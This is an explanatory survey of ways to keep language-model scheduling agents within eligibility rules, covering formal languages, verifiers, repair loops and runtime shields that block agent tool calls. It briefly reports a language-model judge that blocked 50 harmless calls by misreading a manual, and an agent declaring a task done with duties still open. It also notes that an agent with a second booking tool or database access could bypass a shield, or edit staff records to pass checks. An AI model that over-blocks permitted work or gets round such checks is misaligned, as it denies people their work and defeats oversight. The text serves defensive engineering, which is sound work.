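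Sharma and Sharma prove, one statement at a time, that the compiler preserves the meaning of an SDDL program. Every schedule that satisfies the program corresponds to a solution of the solver's model with the same objective value, and the reverse. The compiler also rejects malformed programs and never executes the text as code. An undeclared worker's name causes an error, which helps catch names that language models sometimes invent.

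The compiler can't guarantee that the program matches the planner's request. If the language model mistakenly adds a mode that lets Cho do visit 2, the program is still well formed, and the compiler will translate it without correcting the error.

Sharma and Sharma tested SDDL on the same 300 problems with four fairly small models.

| Model | Direct answer | Solver code | SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
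| Qwen 3.5 (27B) | 23.7% | 21.7% | 55.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 (24B) | 1.3% | 7.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder (30B) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 23.3% |
| Magistral Small (24B) | 1.3% | 2.7% | 15.0% |

With SDDL, Qwen 3.5 27B came close to the best results of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are probably much larger. Both the code and SDDL conditions used CP-SAT and covered the same scheduling concepts, so SDDL's gain over code came from the simpler language, not from access to a solver.

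Much of the gain came from programs that no longer crashed. With SDDL, the share of Qwen's attempts with no readable schedule fell from 62.7% to 16.0%, but the share that ran and still produced no valid schedule rose from 15.6% to 28.7%. Among the programs that ran, 66% produced a valid schedule with SDDL, compared with 58% with ordinary code. SDDL made errors of meaning only somewhat less common among programs that ran, and because more programs ran, it left more of these errors for a checker to catch.

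Qwen's results also varied by problem type. It solved 96% of job-shop problems, 53% of multi-mode project problems and 17% of single-mode project problems. The multi-mode problems are the closest to eligibility problems, because they also require a list of alternatives for each task.

Sharma and Sharma examined 40 failures from the four models and identified the cause in 36. In 19 of them, the program listed every task but omitted or garbled some of the ordering rules. One program included 32 tasks, four resources and every duration and demand correctly, but left out two `before` lines. A model that can omit two lines can also omit an eligibility entry. Omitting a permitted worker gives the solver fewer options, but omitting an ordering rule or weekly limit can make the schedule invalid.

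### Hard rules and preferences in ordinary words

A language model can include a rule but get its strictness wrong. If a planner writes that gas jobs "should" go to licensed engineers, the model may add a penalty for breaking the rule instead of a hard constraint. The solver would then send Cho, who is unlicensed, whenever the saving exceeded the penalty.

In *ASTOR*, a language model writes variables, hard constraints and soft constraints in separate parts of a structured file, and a fixed program checks the file and turns it into Gurobi code. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw tested their system on 355 problems, mostly from travel planning, that mix requirements with preferences. In the travel problems, words that express obligation mark hard constraints and words that express a wish mark low-priority preferences.

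ASTOR found the optimal value on 88.5% of the problems, compared with 83.7% for ordinary solver code and 52.7% for direct answers. On one set of 75 problems with ordered preferences, it made six errors. In five of them, it had added preferences and cost together, so it gave up a preference to reduce cost. It reached the best score on eight of the 15 nurse rosters, one fewer than ordinary solver code.

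A special language doesn't help every model. On a sample of 45 problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 44.4% correctly with ordinary code and 26.7% with ASTOR. Small models did gain from SDDL, which has only seven statements. ASTOR's grammar covers a much wider range of problems and may be harder to write.

Because the hard constraints are listed separately, a planner who can't read solver code can still check whether the licence rule is among them.

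### Finding rules that the model left out

Many systems ask the language model to correct its code only when the program stops with an error. A program that omits a licence rule still runs normally, so the model is never asked to fix it. Missing constraints made up 37.3% of errors on NL4Opt, a set of short word problems, and 20.0% on the more complex problems of Mamo ComplexLP, according to *Opt-Verifier* (2026).

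Comparing the answer with a known optimum also fails to catch some missing rules. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, had experts examine 6,292 formal models and programs written by language models. Even among outputs that reached the correct optimal value, up to 31.1% had a structural error, depending on the language model. A missing rule doesn't change the optimum if the best schedule obeys it anyway, as when Cho lives far from the gas visit. In other cases the rule was in the written mathematics but not in the code, or "exactly two" had become "at most two".

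The OptArgus detector uses several language-model agents. One agent sends each case to specialist agents for objectives, variables, constraints and code, then combines their findings. The detector raised fewer false alarms on correct models and found more of the real errors than a single agent did. It can still overlook an omission, because its judgments also come from language models.

*ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a more exact method for comparing the mathematics with the code. It translates both into one format and passes them to a program that decides whether a set of arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The program searches for a schedule that the code allows and the mathematics forbids, and then for the reverse. If the mathematics contains x_C1 = 0 and the code doesn't, the program returns a schedule with Cho on the gas visit and identifies the missing line.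 If it proves that neither kind of schedule exists, the mathematics and the code allow exactly the same schedules. The method covers linear models, which include most assignment rules.

Language models of six sizes attempted 3,034 problems. Their mathematics and code matched 43.2% of the time before repair and 88.2% after it. Of the repaired outputs, 40.2% matched and had the right answer, while 48% matched and had the wrong answer. If the language model misses the licence rule when it first reads the request, it will probably leave the rule out of both the mathematics and the code.

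Zhang and colleagues therefore also check each version against requirements taken from the original text. They ask whether the formal model allows any schedule that breaks a given requirement. If they can't translate a sentence, they record it as undecided instead of passed. To check eligibility, the planner adds the constraint x_B1 + x_C1 + x_C2 ≥ 1, which requires at least one ineligible assignment, and solves again. A correct model becomes infeasible, which proves that it can't produce an ineligible assignment. The model with the missing line returns a schedule that assigns Cho to visit 1. If the solver times out, the check is inconclusive.

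The test needs a reliable list of forbidden pairs from the staff records. A firm with such a list can also build the formal model directly from it.

### Loading the table instead of writing it

In both tests by Sharma and Sharma, the language model had to copy every number and name into its program. The instructions for solver code forbade the program from reading a file. The failures therefore include many copying errors that a real firm could avoid, because its staff records are already in a database.

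The risk of a copying error grows quickly with the size of the table. A hospital with 120 nurses and four skills has 480 entries in its skill table. If a language model copies each entry with a 0.1% chance of error, independently of the others, it copies the whole table correctly only about 62% of the time. An ordinary program that reads the database and creates variables only for permitted pairs makes no copying errors, and its output doesn't depend on how the planner words the request.

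The language model still has to work out what each job requires. If a customer reports a cold radiator and a smell near the boiler, and the model records a general visit, the loaded table will allow Cho to be assigned. The firm can reduce this risk by making the model choose from a fixed list of job types, each with its required licences, and by sending unclear requests to a person.

Some rules exist only in messages, such as a note that Ben can't climb ladders this month. The model can turn these into extra restrictions, as long as the program only lets them remove names from the database's list of eligible people. If the model misses the note, Ben may get a job that needs a ladder, but misreading a message can't make Cho eligible for gas work without a licence.

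Eligibility rules that nobody has written down can also be inferred from past schedules. In *A Study on Constraint Extraction and Exception Exclusion in Care Worker Scheduling*, Suenaga, Furuta and Ono (2025) did this without a language model. They counted how often each worker did each type of shift in 36 months of rosters from a care home in Kagoshima, Japan, and used the counts to infer which shifts each person could do. CP-SAT then scheduled another 12 months. Its rosters broke none of the hard rules that the manager had described in interviews, including the rule that staff get only shifts they are able to work.

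The method infers what people are allowed to do from what they have done. It can therefore miss a licence that someone gained last month and has not yet used, or treat someone as eligible because they once covered a shift against the rules. Suenaga and colleagues removed months and days with unusual staffing to limit such exceptions, and added rules for new staff by hand, copying those of similar colleagues. They also merged ten types of day shift into one, including the early shift whose worker leads the day team. The results therefore mostly concern night work and provide little evidence about who may lead. A firm could use such a method to draft an eligibility table, which a manager would check against the licences.

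### Programs that search without a formal model

A language model can also skip the solver and write its own search program. Such a program might start with any schedule and keep swapping jobs between workers while the result improves. Every type of swap then has to check eligibility. If one type doesn't check licences, the program can assign a job to an ineligible worker at any point in the search. This kind of program also can't prove that no valid schedule exists.

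In *CO-Bench*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on 36 kinds of problem, including crew scheduling, job shops and vehicle routing. Agents built on OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a program, received its score on practice problems, and revised it over 64 steps. The final program had 10 seconds for each test problem. The researchers compared it with established solvers, which they had spent about half an hour choosing and tuning for each kind of problem.

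FunSearch, the agent with the highest average score, scored 0.842 against 0.797 for the established solvers, where 1 matches the best known solution. The agents did slightly worse on validity. The strictest measure counts a kind of problem only if the program returned a valid answer to every test case within the time limit. The established solvers managed this for 22 of the 36 kinds, the best agents on this measure for 20, and FunSearch for 18, so choosing a program by average score would have meant choosing one of the less reliable ones.

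Two agents failed mostly by breaking constraints, while FunSearch and two others mostly ran out of time. Bugs that stopped the code from running were the least common cause of failure. The test doesn't count eligibility breaches separately, and its models date from early 2025. As one agent revised its programs, they called an existing solver for more kinds of problem, reaching nine of the 36 by the end.

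### Routes and robots

Programs that solve routing problems are harder to write than those for most scheduling problems because each routing variant combines several rules. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLM Agents for Complex Vehicle Routing Problems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents RLEA, a system in which a language model writes the solver program and a small neural network chooses the next step when the program fails. The network can have the model revise the code, look up the solver's documentation, or reuse lessons from earlier attempts.

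On 48 routing variants, RLEA succeeded 62.5% of the time with Google's OR-Tools and 43.8% with Gurobi. The previous best system, DRoC, reached 45.8% and 35.4%. Success meant that the code ran and the solver returned a feasible solution, so a program that omits a rule can still count as a success, because the solver checks only the rules in the program. RLEA also stops revising once its answer is within 5% of a known optimal value, which a firm with a new problem wouldn't have.

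The variants combine nine kinds of rule, such as capacity, time windows, and pickups that must come before deliveries. None of these rules restricts which vehicles may serve which customers, so the results don't show whether a model would include a rule like "long trucks can't enter narrow yards."

A language model can also do less of the formal work. Palmieri and Marino (2026), in *Hybrid task planning and scheduling in heterogeneous multi-agent systems*, schedule teams of humans and robots with different capacities. The language model only breaks a plain-language job description into an ordered list of actions. Constraint programming then assigns each action to a human or robot and schedules it. This design improved both feasibility and solution quality over the methods they compared it with.

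The design suits eligibility constraints because the language model never chooses the worker. If the solver takes each robot's capabilities from a fixed table, the model can't assign a heavy lift to a robot that is too weak. The model can still describe the lift wrongly or leave out a step, such as shutting off the gas before a repair, and the solver will schedule the flawed job without reporting an error.

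## Checking a finished schedule and asking for repairs

When a finished schedule fails the checker, software can send the errors back to the language model and prompt it for a new schedule, so the planner doesn't have to fix it by hand. This works whether the model wrote the schedule itself or wrote a program for a solver.

1. The language model proposes a complete schedule.
2. A checker compares the schedule with the source data and lists every broken rule.
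3. If the list is empty, the loop ends and the firm can issue the schedule.
4. Otherwise, the software adds the list to the request and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

With the three visits, the loop might run like this:

| Round | Visit 1 (gas) | Visit 2 (electrical) | Visit 3 (general) | Checker's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cho | Ana | Ben | Cho can't do gas work |
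| 2 | Ana | Cho | Ben | Cho can't do electrical work |
| 3 | Ana | Ben | Cho | Empty |

In round 2 the model fixed the reported breach by swapping Cho and Ana, but the swap caused a new breach. The checker therefore has to test the whole schedule in every round, not only the part that changed.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) named this design LLM-Modulo. The paper argued that language models can't plan reliably or check their own plans, but are good at suggesting candidate plans for other programs to test. With feedback from a checker, a model solved 82% of block-stacking puzzles within 15 rounds. When the actions were given misleading names, it solved only about 10%, because it rarely guessed a plausible plan.

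They also kept people out of the loop. A person who helps the model draft after draft may steer it to the answer without noticing, and large problems would take too much of that person's time. Instead, people help write the rules once, before the loop starts.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on four sets of scheduling problems, with up to ten rounds.

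| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meetings across a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar appointments | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The loop helped in every case but left many problems unsolved, especially the largest ones. Of 200 trips through ten cities, GPT-4o planned none correctly without the loop and six with it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from eight to 15.

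### What an accepted schedule guarantees

If the checker's code and data are correct, every schedule it accepts satisfies all the rules it encodes. This is true even with a poor language model, which only makes the check-and-repair loop fail more often. If the checker looks up every assignment in the current licence records, an ineligible assignment can't pass.

The guarantee doesn't cover rules missing from the checker. A checker that reads the type of licence but not the expiry date will accept a worker whose licence has lapsed. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write checkers, which matched the benchmarks' own checkers after small corrections, mostly to syntax. A firm could do the same for complicated rules, but an eligibility check is only a few lines of code, so a programmer can easily write and review it.

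A checker can also be too strict. The calendar benchmark originally compared each answer with a single correct time, although some problems had several. Gundawar and colleagues had to change it to accept all of them. A checker with the original fault still rejects every invalid schedule, but it also makes the loop discard valid ones.

The loop may also miss a valid schedule, because it can only accept what the model proposes. Ten failed rounds therefore correspond to a solver's "unknown", not to "infeasible". If Ben is ill, no valid schedule exists, but the loop would use all its rounds without establishing this. The matching method described earlier would show it at once, so it makes sense to run that method before the first round.

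Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient than the check-and-repair loop on problems the solver can handle. They recommend the loop for a wider range of problems because checkers are easier to combine than solvers, and a checker can be a simulation. A firm that has only eligibility rules and working hours to enforce has little reason to start with the loop.

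### How much extra rounds help

On the 300 problems that Sharma and Sharma used to compare direct answers with solver code, GPT-5.5 wrote a feasible schedule directly 57% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 57% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one feasible schedule 92% of the time (1 − 0.43³).

However, the 57% is an average of 98% on job shops, 53% on multi-mode projects and 20% on single-mode projects. Three independent attempts at those rates would solve nearly all the job shops, 90% of the multi-mode projects and 49% of the single-mode ones, or 79% overall. The rate also varies within each type, since large projects are harder than small ones, which lowers the 79% further. If the model always solved only the same 57% of problems, extra attempts would solve no more.

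Measured results show the same clustering. In *LLMs as Packagers of HPC Software* (2025), GPT-5 wrote installation recipes for scientific software and received error messages after each failure. It succeeded on 74% of packages within 5 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would imply 98% within 15 attempts, but the success rate levelled off at 83% after about 15, although the test allowed 30.

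*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the gains from up to ten repair rounds in six setups that write, test or translate code, using three inexpensive models. Most of the gain came in the first three or four rounds. The fifth round raised the number of completed tasks by at most 5.9%, and the tenth by at most 0.2%. These are software tasks, so the best number of rounds for scheduling may differ.

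The most recent scheduling test is in *RAC* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Nine models each made three proposals for each of 30 job-shop problems, with feedback from a checker between proposals. In one version of the test, the model wrote a program that produced the schedule. A schedule passed if it was valid and at most 25% longer than the shortest possible one. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the pass rate that three independent attempts would reach if each had the same chance of passing as the first.

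| Model | First proposal | Third proposal | Three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7% | 100% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 80.0% | 94% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.7% | 63.3% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 23.3% | 30.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

Across all nine models, the pass rate rose from 41.9% to 59.6%. Claude Opus 5 improved far more than chance would explain, so it evidently used the feedback well. The strongest models passed every problem of this size, though 30 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

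The other models' results partly reflect the test's design. The test scored the third proposal even if an earlier one had passed, so a model could replace a valid schedule with an invalid one. A firm's software should stop at the first valid schedule, or keep the best valid one if it asks for improvements.

None of these tests counts eligibility breaches separately, and the job shops give the model no choice of machine.

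### Detailed messages or a bare "invalid"

In principle, a detailed error message should help a lot. Suppose a firm assigns 20 visits to 20 people, one each, which makes about 2.4 × 10^18 possible schedules. The message "invalid" rules out only the schedule that was checked, while "Cho can't do visit 1" rules out every schedule that gives her that visit, or one in 20.

Language models don't always benefit from the extra information. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each type, with up to 15 rounds with a correct checker. They also asked the same question up to 15 times without feedback and accepted the first correct answer.

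| Feedback | Block stacking | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checker | 40% | 16% |
| "Invalid" only | 60% | 38% |
| First error | 87% | 37% |
| All errors | 83% | 34% |
| Same question again | 68% | 40% |

Graph colouring is the closer of the two to scheduling. Each point in a graph gets a colour, and connected points must differ, much as overlapping jobs must go to different workers. In this task, naming the errors made no clear difference compared with repeating the question. Repeating the question also used fewer tokens, because the request didn't grow with a history of failed attempts. In block stacking, naming one error helped considerably, and listing all of them added nothing.

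Gundawar and colleagues found a similar pattern in calendar scheduling with the small model GPT-4o-mini. Telling the model only that its schedule was wrong consistently worked worse than listing every error, but giving it just the first error worked about as well as the full list. Asking for several schedules in each round helped more, raising success after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%.

Another option is to remove forbidden choices from the request. For travel itineraries, Gundawar and colleagues deleted any accommodation that had failed the checker, such as a studio with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. A scheduling firm already knows who is eligible, so it can list only those people beside each visit from the start, though it still needs the checker.

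### Models that review their own schedules

Earlier tests showed that models can misstate the cost of their own schedules. They can also misjudge whether a plan is valid. When Stechly and colleagues replaced the checker with GPT-4, success in graph colouring fell from 16% to 2%. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop would keep discarding correct answers until it ran out of rounds.

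Self-review worked better on block stacking, where it raised success from 40% to 55%. However, GPT-4 accepted 18.6% of the wrong plans and rejected 15.5% of the right ones. At those rates, if 40 of 100 first drafts are right, GPT-4 accepts about 34 right plans and 11 wrong ones, so about a quarter of the plans it accepts are wrong.

Better evidence for self-review comes from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), in which Gemini 1.5 Pro checked each action in turn by looking up its preconditions, deciding whether they held and writing down the resulting state. On puzzles with three to five blocks, success rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% with a majority vote among five reviews. With feedback from a correct checker instead, it was 91.5%.

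Most of this gain depended on the instructions. In a test with three to seven blocks, the full instructions raised success from 55.7% to 79.5%, while asking the model to evaluate the plan raised it only from 56.1% to 57.5%. The gap between self-review and the checker was wider on harder puzzles. In the main test with three to seven blocks, self-review reached 79.5% and the checker 92.7%. The most common error was accepting a wrong plan, which is the dangerous error for eligibility.

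These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably review better. But checking an eligibility rule step by step amounts to reading the table row by row, which a short program does without error. A model's review makes more sense for rules that exist only in prose, where it can add objections but not overrule the table.

Unreliable review can also make a schedule worse with each round. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe this with two probabilities. A repair turns an invalid plan into a valid one with probability α, and damages a valid plan with probability β. If the loop repairs every plan in every round, the share of valid plans Q changes as

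Q_next = Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α.

With repeated repair, the share of valid schedules moves towards α/(α + β), where α is the chance that a repair fixes an invalid schedule and β is the chance that it breaks a valid one. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, that is 60%. If 80% of first drafts are valid, one round of repair lowers the share to 70%, and the next lowers it to 65%. The reviewer may still accept more and more schedules, because the repairs fit its mistakes. In one of the tests by Wu and colleagues, on school mathematics problems, their method for deciding when to stop beat five fixed rounds of repair by 60.6 percentage points, using 0.72 rounds on average. With a correct checker, the loop stops as soon as it has a valid schedule, so no later repair can damage it.

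### Handing the repair to a program

A program can also make the repair itself. In *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026), a language model proposes the order of jobs on each machine in a job shop. An algorithm then deletes duplicate jobs, adds missing ones to the end of the queue, and arranges the steps so that each follows its predecessor. The result is always feasible because a job shop without deadlines always has a valid schedule and the algorithm never has to find an eligible worker.

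If workers are scarce, a solver can repair the schedule, but it may need to change assignments that break no rule. In round 1 of the example, the only breach is Cho on visit 1. If the software keeps the other two assignments and has a solver refill visit 1, only Cho is free, so the solver reports "infeasible" although a valid schedule exists. It is safer to let the solver change any assignment while keeping as many of the model's choices as the rules allow, which in this example means changing all three.

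*The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* explains that a head nurse can also guide this kind of repair by locking or clearing shifts and by giving the solver lists of wanted and unwanted shifts.

The solver can also handle more of the scheduling from the start, so that fewer schedules need repair. In the other version of Zheng and colleagues' test, the models gave only job priorities and statements such as "this step must end before that one starts". A scheduling program turned these into exact times and rejected contradictory statements instead of quietly changing them. The first proposals passed 93.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% when the models wrote code and revised it twice. After two revisions, 96.3% passed. Kimi K2.7 passed all 30 problems at first but only 29 after the revisions, so a later proposal could still be worse.

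Xiu and colleagues likewise observe in their survey of vehicle routing that the most reliable systems for writing formal models usually combine language models with solvers, rule checkers or template libraries.

### Choosing which rule to relax

Repair can't succeed if the rules contradict each other, and someone then has to decide which rule to change. A minimal conflicting set shows the planner which rules conflict, but not the trade-offs of each possible fix. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents MOID, which offers the planner several ways to resolve an infeasible routing problem.

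MOID scores how badly a route breaks the hard constraints, then searches for routes that are short and break them as little as possible. It keeps each route that no other route beats on both measures, so it may keep a short route that overloads a van alongside a longer one that overloads it less. A language model then writes a program that turns each route into a suggestion, such as a larger load limit or a later delivery time.

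The simpler of the two methods sets each broken limit to the value the route needs. If a van may carry 10 pallets and the route gives it 12, the suggested limit is 12. In tests with 100 routes, this produced more correct suggestions than a method that also tries to make the route optimal under the new limits.

The researchers tested MOID on 50 types of infeasible routing problem with 25 stops. They compared it with OptiChat, which explains infeasible models in conversation and looks for the smallest change that makes them feasible, and with an earlier system that returns the route that breaks the rules by the smallest total amount. On four types of problem, MOID's options covered the trade-off between distance and broken rules much better, partly because the other two systems don't try to balance the two goals. All the systems received correct code for each problem, so the comparison doesn't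 test whether they read the rules correctly.

The rules in these problems cover load, distance, time windows, pickups before deliveries, stops that must share a vehicle, and the order of priority customers. None of them restricts which vehicles may serve which customers, so MOID's tests don't show what it would do with an eligibility rule. The simpler method would treat an eligibility rule like any other limit. The rule that keeps Cho off the gas visit is x_C1 ≤ 0. A schedule that sends her there has x_C1 = 1, so the method would suggest raising the limit to 1, which would let an unlicensed worker repair a boiler.

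The software therefore has to keep eligibility out of the score and never create variables for forbidden assignments. Suppose customers in narrow yards have ordered 12 pallets, only the small van can enter, and it carries 10. If the score penalizes breaking the yard rule like any other breach, sending the long truck may score best because it is already passing nearby. If the truck has no variable for those customers, the search can only propose changes the firm could make, such as a second trip for the van, a longer shift for its driver, or delivery of two pallets the next day. The software should also exclude raising the van's load limit if only 10 pallets fit.

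## Runtime shields that block ineligible assignments

A checker can stop a bad schedule only if the schedule is complete before anyone acts on it. An agent that books people one at a time needs a test at every booking, and a runtime shield provides one. It sits between the agent's tool call and the live schedule and handles each call in three steps:

1. It reads the proposed assignment, such as Cho on visit 1 at 9:00 on Tuesday.
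2. It looks up Cho's qualifications and existing bookings in the firm's records.
3. It allows the booking, blocks it and returns a reason, or replaces it with a permitted one.

Runtime shields come from reinforcement learning, where a policy may try something dangerous while it is running. According to *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the method that Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018 computes a shield from a formal statement of the rules, and the shield then intercepts the policy's choices. Unlike a mask inside a neural policy, a shield also works with a model whose internals the firm can't access.

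If the shield replaces Cho with Ana, it has to tell the agent, which may otherwise still treat Ana as free an hour later. The shield must also be the only way to change the schedule. An agent with a second booking tool or the database password can bypass it, and an agent that can edit staff qualifications can make any eligibility check pass.

### Testing whether the other visits still fit

Suppose the agent starts with visit 2 and proposes Ana. A one-step shield finds that she is eligible and books her. The agent then proposes Ben, Cho and Ana in turn for visit 1. The shield blocks Ben and Cho because neither can do gas work, and Ana because she already has a visit. It has prevented every ineligible assignment, but visit 1 is unfilled, and every further request for it will fail unless the agent cancels Ana's booking. The agent can't do that if she has already set off.

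A shield with lookahead also checks whether the remaining visits can still be matched with the remaining people. If the agent proposes Ana for visit 2, the shield finds that neither Ben nor Cho can do visit 1, so it blocks the booking and reports visit 1 as the reason. If the agent proposes Ben for visit 2, the shield allows it because Ana can still take visit 1 and Cho visit 3. It would block Ben for visit 3 because only Ana would be left for both visits 1 and 2. The look-ahead masks in routing policies can miss this kind of mistake.

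The shield doesn't need to solve the matching problem from scratch each time. It can keep a private plan that covers every open job, and update the plan when the agent proposes worker w for job j:

1. If w isn't eligible for j or already has a booking, block the request.
2. If the plan already pairs w with j, allow it.
3. If the plan gives w no job, put w on j in the plan, release the person who was there, and allow the request.
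4. If the plan gives w another job k, set w and j aside and search for someone else for k, moving other planned people if necessary.
5. If the search succeeds, save the new plan and allow the request. If it fails, block the request and return the group of jobs that the search reached.

In the example, moving Ana to visit 2 leaves visit 1 as job k, and the search fails at once.

Each search follows a permitted pairing at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of permitted pairings. With 100 open jobs and 120 people, there are at most 12,000 pairings, and a search takes milliseconds. Building the first plan takes up to one search per job.

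As long as the staff and the jobs don't change, the agent can't reach a dead end, because every booking in the plan remains available. When a new job arrives, the shield runs one more search to fit it into the plan. If that fails, the available people can't cover all the open jobs without changing a confirmed booking, and the shield can report which jobs compete for the same people. The firm may still be able to take the new job by dropping one of the others. The shield can't predict whether a future caller will need Ana, but the firm can keep her in reserve by adding a standby job that only a gas engineer can fill.

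### When times and capacities matter

Matching isn't enough when job lengths vary or when travel and fixed time slots matter. The shield can then use an exact solver to check whether a complete schedule is still possible with the confirmed bookings and the proposed one.

| Solver's status | Shield's response |
|---|---|
| Feasible or optimal | Allow the booking and save the solver's schedule as the new plan |
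| Infeasible | Block the booking |
| Unknown | Block the booking and offer one from the saved plan |

The last response lets the agent continue when the solver runs out of time, because the saved plan was complete before the new request arrived. The shield may refuse some safe bookings this way, but it never allows one that it hasn't shown to be safe.

A test that takes less computation ignores the times and runs only the matching. If the matching fails, the booking leaves no way to complete the schedule, but if it succeeds, the timing may still make the schedule impossible.

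Zhou and colleagues use the same pattern for agents that operate power grids. Their shield applies each proposed action to a copy of the simulated grid's state and tests the result. Each check takes 17.5 to 30 milliseconds. A solver completing a large roster could take much longer, so the firm would need to set a time limit for each booking.

### Why blocking can't fill every job

A shield can block bad bookings, but it can't make the agent produce good ones. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers shields that must decide before an irreversible action takes effect. Ray proves that if such a shield must stop every violation and never interfere with a sequence of actions that follows the rules, it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation becomes final at a definite step. The shield must also be able to recognise that step from past actions and the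 data it can read.

"No unlicensed person does gas work" is a safety property because booking Cho for gas work violates it immediately. "Never enter a dead end", the rule that the matching test enforces, is also a safety property. "Every visit eventually gets a person" is not one, because no single step breaks it. While visit 1 is empty, the agent could still fill it with its next call.

Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the shield blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed it. If it allows the payment, it can't make the agent confirm. A shield that can replace actions as well as block them can't enforce a wider range of rules than one that only blocks them.

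A deadline doesn't solve the problem. If visit 1 needs a person by 9:00 and the agent assigns no one, the failure becomes final at 9:00, but there is no tool call for the shield to block.

A monitor that can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce Ray's rule. A firm can likewise keep bookings as drafts and release them only when every visit has someone assigned. For urgent work that must start before the schedule is complete, the firm can have ordinary software fill the remaining visits from the shield's saved plan if the agent stops.

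### Tracking what remains to be done

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that guides the agent as well as blocking calls. The shield keeps a list of open duties, which are things the task or the rules require that the agent hasn't yet done. For example, a request to book a trip opens a duty that only a confirmed booking closes. After each permitted call, the shield reminds the agent of its open duties and suggests a call that would make progress. It also rejects the agent's attempt to declare the task done while a duty is open.

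To build the shield, language models translate a written manual into rules about the order of calls and the values each call may contain. A program then treats the ordering rules as a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses the result. The program marks a call unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable.

This system is the closest of these to the matching test, but it would probably still allow Ana to be booked for visit 2, leaving no one for visit 1. The game covers the type of call, such as "book a person", while a separate test covers the values in it. Booking someone for visit 2 is a good step, and Ana is a permitted value, so neither part would detect that she is the only person eligible for visit 1.

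The experiments show why a shield should offer guidance as well as block calls. In one travel task, the customer asked for business class on a short flight, which the manual forbids without an urgent reason. A shield that only blocked calls stopped the request in 13 of 20 runs, but five of those runs ended without any flight. MENTOR suggested the same booking in economy. In another task, DynaGuard, a language-model judge, blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misread the manual.

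Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and measured the chance that all five runs succeed.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

MENTOR helped both models in every domain, but many tasks still failed. In these tests, the agent had at most 40 calls, and after 25 the shield stopped refusing "done", even with duties open. This prevents endless loops, but a scheduling system should pass unfinished tasks to a person instead. Anand and colleagues describe the added time as negligible. The language model that turns written requests and results into data for the shield cost at most 1.2 US cents per task.

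### Agent-C and Soteria

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks each tool call against a formal list of rules. A rule can refer to earlier calls and their results, and to live data obtained through read-only functions. Before a call runs, Agent-C adds it to the record of the session and has a solver test whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. It discards the call if the solver finds none or times out. Agent-C can go back and rewrite a faulty call during generation if the model runs on the firm's own computers, but it has to request a new call if an outside company hosts the model.

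*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a plan, which a language model writes as a set of steps with conditions for moving between them. Before the agent uses any tool, a proof program checks that each call in the plan meets its input conditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path follows the rules. If the plan fails, the model gets the error and tries again, up to eight times. A monitor then checks each real call, since the agent can depart from the plan and some plans never pass in full. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent how to continue.

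The table shows conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no written rule, and the share in which it also completed the task. The retail and airline tests simulate customer service, with a language model playing the customer. Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files, documents and a command line.

| Shield and test | Model | Conformance alone | Conformance with shield | Success alone | Success with shield |
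|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Agent-C, airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Agent-C, airline | GPT-5 | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
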